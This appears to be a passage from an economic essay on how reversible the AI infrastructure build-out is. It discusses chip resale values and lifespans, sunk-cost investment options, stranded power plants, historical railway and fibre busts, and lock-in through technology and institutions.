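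AI chips currently do much better than that. HardverFokusz.hu's *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026), a Hungarian news report, cites data showing that Nvidia's B200 chips resell for 158% of their original price. Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls AI chips "fungible", meaning interchangeable, and thinks they would make good loan collateral, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia's AI chips carry "the lowest" risk*.

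But resale prices are high because chips are scarce. Almost any AI company can use a second-hand B200, while few other businesses can, which makes it more like a steel plant than an office computer. A company that gave up on AI today could recover its money by selling its chips, but if the whole industry tried to sell at once, there would be hardly any buyers.

Sunk costs give investors a reason to wait, rather than making a build-out unstoppable. Pindyck shows this with an imaginary factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 this year, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At 10% interest, an investor who builds now expects to gain $300. An investor who waits a year, and builds only if the price rises, expects a gain worth $386 today. Waiting is worth $86 more because the investor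 can't recover the $800 once the factory is built.

Dixit and Pindyck (1995), in *The New Option View of Investment*, present this as a correction to orthodox investment theory. Their view fits TSMC, which has raised its spending more slowly than its sales. The hyperscalers have not waited, perhaps because they fear that rivals would take their customers in the meantime, an exception Pindyck allows for.

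The example also shows that an asset can stay in use after its owner has lost money on it. If the widget price falls to $50, the factory is worth only $550, and whoever paid $800 for it has lost $250. The factory keeps making widgets, though, because it costs nothing to run.

### How long the chips would last

If chip sales grow 2.5-fold each year, then for every 100 chips sold in the past 12 months, companies sold 40 the year before, 16 the year before that, and so on, for a total of about 167. So the past 12 months account for about 60% of all chips ever sold. The rounded estimates for 2025 give a higher share, about two-thirds.

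Suppose all sales then stop and every chip works for the same length of time. The table shows the share of all chips ever sold that would still be running.

| Years after sales stop | Chips last 3 years | Chips last 5 years | Chips last 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 97% | over 99% |
| 2 | 60% | 94% | over 99% |
| 3 | none | 84% | 99% |
| 4 | none | 60% | 97% |
| 5 | none | none | 94% |
| 7 | none | none | 60% |
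| 8 | none | none | none |

The stock of chips barely shrinks for years, and then most of it disappears within about 12 months because most of the chips are nearly the same age. A longer chip life delays the collapse but doesn't change its shape. Real chips would fail at different ages, so the decline would be more gradual.

Estimates of how long AI chips last vary widely. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts their useful life at one to three years, partly based on a claim by an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke, a software engineer, doubts that the architect had seen Google's actual failure rates. He points out that Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs in full use. He also cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia launched in 2020.

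Part of the disagreement comes from a misread statistic. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) quotes the data scientist David Bader, who says that about 9% of GPUs fail each year. The figure probably comes from Meta, which recorded 220 interruptions from faulty GPUs or their memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. That is about nine interruptions a year for every 100 chips. But Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, explains that Meta was counting interruptions, and that a restart fixes most memory errors.

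Records of chips that operators physically replaced give much lower rates. Zeoli reports annual rates of 0.36% for A100s and 0.82% for H100s at one American supercomputing centre. At 0.82% a year, 92% of chips would still work after ten years, compared with 39% at Bader's rate. The H100 figure is uncertain, since it implies just two replacements over 146 days, and chips may fail more often as they age. More reassuringly, another laboratory ran 27,756 of Nvidia's older V100s hard for five and a half years, and only 0.4% ever had a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip can't correct by itself.

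Cloud companies have usually retired chips for other reasons. Google shut down its last P100s nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft retired its V100s after eight. Individual chips may have been in use for less time, because companies keep buying a model for some years after its launch.

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that a working H100 is worth almost nothing once its power and cooling cost more than customers will pay for its output. An H100 needs about 1.75 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, which costs about 18 cents an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. An owner who has already paid for the chip should keep running it as long as it earns more than that, plus a little for upkeep.

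So far customers are paying enough. *‘2~3년이면 끝’이라던 GPU…6년 된 엔비디아 A100, 2029년까지 돈 번다*, a Korean news report by Park (2026), describes the cloud company CoreWeave's new contracts to rent out Nvidia's six-year-old A100 chips until 2029. Park presents this as evidence against the investor Michael Burry, who says AI chips earn enough to cover their costs for only two or three years. Burry estimated that large technology companies would understate their equipment's loss of value by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025). In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) replies that the fact that old chips still work doesn't prove that the accounts are right or that the investment has earned enough.

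Premise 6 depends on why an old chip would stop earning money. Usually, the reason is that newer chips do the same work with less electricity. A ban on new chips would prevent that, so old chips would stay in use longer, and eight years or more would be a better assumption than three. But in a bust, customers would disappear and owners might switch off chips that still worked.

In either case, computing capacity lasts only if people keep choosing to pay for replacement chips. An estimated 53 million H100-equivalents will be in service at the end of 2026. If chips last five years, maintaining that capacity means replacing an average of nearly 11 million a year, about a third of what companies are on course to buy in 2026. The cost would fall as compute got cheaper, so people who wanted to maintain that capacity could easily afford to.

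### Idle power plants

Power stations and grid lines last much longer than chips. A data centre could replace its five-year chips five times during the 30-year life of a gas plant. In *Carbon Lock-In*, Seto, Davis and colleagues point to large capital costs and long lifetimes as reasons why energy systems are particularly prone to lock-in, where existing technology shuts out the alternatives.

If AI companies stopped buying electricity, power plants on the grid could sell it to other customers, perhaps at a lower price. Gas plants that supply a single data centre may have no grid connection, so they could lose their only customer. Smaller turbines can be moved, though, so their owners could still sell them. A power station keeps more of its value in an AI bust than a chip does, provided it can reach other customers.

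A power plant becomes a stranded asset if it loses its value before its owner has recovered the cost. Who bears the loss depends on who built it. If an independent power company did, its shareholders and lenders bear the loss, unless an AI company has promised to buy the electricity and can still pay. A regulated utility can often pass the cost on to its customers. *Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) cites evidence that government policy had removed the risk of investing in power plants, which made even modest returns attractive.

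Suppose a utility builds a $2.4 billion gas plant for a data centre and recovers the money evenly over 30 years, at $80 million a year before interest. The data centre's owner signs a 15-year contract but goes bankrupt after five years, having paid $400 million. If the utility has a million other customers and can't sell the power elsewhere, each of them owes $2,000, or $80 a year for the next 25 years. If the owner had honoured the whole contract, each customer would still owe $1,200, because the contract covers only half of the 30 years.

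A large-load tariff reduces this risk only while the customer is solvent. Regulators could also require a deposit, or a guarantee from a richer company. The safest protection is to avoid building ahead of demand, since much of the 191 GW that Orennia considers at risk after the midterms may never need a power station.

### Railways and optical fibre

When an infrastructure boom collapses, investors can lose money while the public keeps the network. British companies built about 6,200 miles of railway, more than half the length of today's network, under laws that Parliament passed from 1844 to 1846. Railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850. But the companies had already paid for the most expensive parts of a railway, such as cuttings, bridges and tunnels, so trains could keep running if they earned enough to cover their operating costs.

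The telecoms boom of the late 1990s ended in much the same way. Companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone could use, and several went bankrupt, including WorldCom and Global Crossing in 2002. New owners bought networks for a fraction of what they had cost. Fibre can lie unused in the ground for years without losing much value, and engineers later increased its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end.

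Chips don't keep their value the way railway track and fibre do. If compute per dollar improves by 30% a year, a chip left unused for five years competes with new ones that offer 3.7 times as much compute for the same money. The AI equivalents of track and fibre are the buildings, grid connections, power stations and chip factories. If the four largest hyperscalers all divide their spending as Google does, roughly $255 billion of the $730 billion they plan to spend in 2026 will go to assets that could last for decades. A bust would therefore leave behind fewer useful assets per dollar spent than the railways did.

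Even the railways weren't permanent. Britain closed thousands of miles of line in the 1960s, after passengers and freight had moved to the roads.

### When going back costs more each year

Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) gave a standard account of how one technology shuts out another. Puffert's *Path Dependence* illustrates it with numbers. Some buyers prefer technology A and others prefer B. Each buyer values their favourite at 10 points and the other at 8, and a technology gains one point for every ten people who adopt it, because use improves it. At first people buy both. But if A happens to get more than 20 adopters ahead, its lead is worth more than two points, so even people who would have preferred B choose A, and B never recovers.

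This kind of lock-in requires returns that keep rising with adoption. Arthur (1983) noted in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the argument, that both technologies can survive if returns level off. Wider adoption can also make a technology less attractive by raising the price of its inputs.

AI hardware meets Arthur's condition only in part. Nvidia's programming software, CUDA, becomes more valuable as more people write programs for it, which favours Nvidia's chips. But Google and Amazon have designed rival chips and use them in huge numbers. Popularity can also make a technology more expensive, as it clearly does when memory prices rise 4.5-fold in a year.

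Arthur's model also assumes that everybody needs one of two technologies, so it can show which one wins but not whether demand for both could fall. Even if Nvidia shut out Google's chips completely, people could still use far fewer AI chips of any kind.

Lock-in in Arthur's sense isn't permanent either. A small tax or subsidy has no effect on it, but a large one can bring the losing technology back. Arthur uses the example of which side of the road people drive on. No driver gains by switching alone, but in 1967 the Swedish government made everyone switch from the left to the right on a single morning.

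Long-lived equipment creates a weaker form of path dependence, which Puffert calls trivial because it ends when the equipment wears out. The standard distance between railway rails has outlasted the equipment first built for it. George Stephenson copied it from horse-drawn coal tramways, and over half of the world's railway routes now use it. None of the early nineteenth-century equipment that depended on it is still in service, but railways rarely replace all their track and trains at once, so new equipment has to fit what is already there.

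Data centres have a looser version of this. Chips, cooling, buildings and power lines wear out at different times, so an owner with a gigawatt of power and a suitable building has good reason to install new chips when the old ones fail. But while a train can't run on track it doesn't fit, many of these owners could find another use for their power.

Economists disagree about how often lock-in traps people in arrangements they would rather leave. Puffert reports that Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis expect people to escape a bad arrangement when the benefits exceed the costs. In their view, typists keep the QWERTY keyboard because the best-known alternative is at most 2% to 6% more efficient, which is too little to justify retraining. By the same reasoning, a society might keep its AI data centres because it thinks they are worth keeping.

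The difficulty of going back could grow fastest for AI's users. A company that replaces its translators with AI can probably rehire some of them a year later. But if few people train as translators over the next 20 years, the company would then have to wait for new ones to learn. This could happen even if AI used no more compute than it does now.

### What people can't unlearn

If a government closed a data centre, engineers would still know how to train a model. Developers also can't recall a model once they have released its weights for anyone to download. A model with a trillion parameters, each taking up one byte, fits on an ordinary one-terabyte drive. People could keep thousands of copies at almost no cost, including in countries that never agreed to a ban.

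These copies don't preserve the many chips needed to serve a large model to millions of people, and if nobody made new chips, the supply would eventually run out. Developers could still start again more cheaply, since they would already have better algorithms and know that the method works.

Practical skills are easier to lose than published methods. Some chipmaking know-how might disappear if factories closed for a decade. In the 2000s the United States had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a secret material in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the people who had made it were gone. So even knowledge isn't always permanent, though the knowledge in a downloaded model is very likely to survive.

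### Interests that defend the build-out

The historian Thomas Hughes used "momentum" for the resistance to change that large technologies acquire, which involves people and organisations as well as machines. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that engineers learn specialised skills, manufacturers build factories for the necessary parts, and banks come to depend on the system's success. All of them therefore have reasons to keep the system going.

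Even a technology with momentum can grow very differently where politicians want different things. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) describes how greater London had 65 electricity companies and ten frequencies early in the twentieth century, while Chicago had a single cheap system. British engineers were just as capable, but Parliament had kept electricity supply within the boundaries of local governments, some of which dated from the Middle Ages.

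Unruh applies similar ideas to fossil fuels. He argues that technology and institutions become locked in together because each helps the other grow. For example, American carmakers needed roads, and makers of cement, rubber and paving bricks were among those who lobbied the government to build them. The roads brought more cars, which strengthened the lobby. Successful companies also tend to reinvest their profits in what they already do. Nearly 90% of American investment from 1952 to 1995 came from companies' own cash flow, according to figures Unruh cites.

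The AI build-out has some of these features. The hyperscalers long paid for data centres out of their own profits, but outside lenders now have money at stake as well. Park reports that Nvidia plans a financing platform with six large financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, that aims to bring more than $500 billion of other investors' money into AI infrastructure. If the platform succeeds, many more investors will stand to lose money should the build-out stop, and they may press governments to rescue it. Utilities that have built power stations for AI and towns that depend on data centres for taxes would have a similar interest.

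But Unruh's condition requires institutions to support the technology, and so far they are divided between speeding up data centres and pausing them. A road lobby in the 1920s could promise a road most voters would use, but a data centre's neighbours may get little from it except a higher electricity bill.

Unruh also writes that carbon lock-in is "not conceptualized as a permanent condition", and Unruh (2002) argues that escaping it may take pressure from outside the system. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) extends Hughes's account to what happens after a system has gained momentum, using cases such as American trolleys and British coal. Both declined even though workers, owners and politicians depended on them. The coal industry's decline took most of a century. That is longer than any AI chip will last, but not much longer than some of the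 power stations and grid lines that companies are now building for AI will last.
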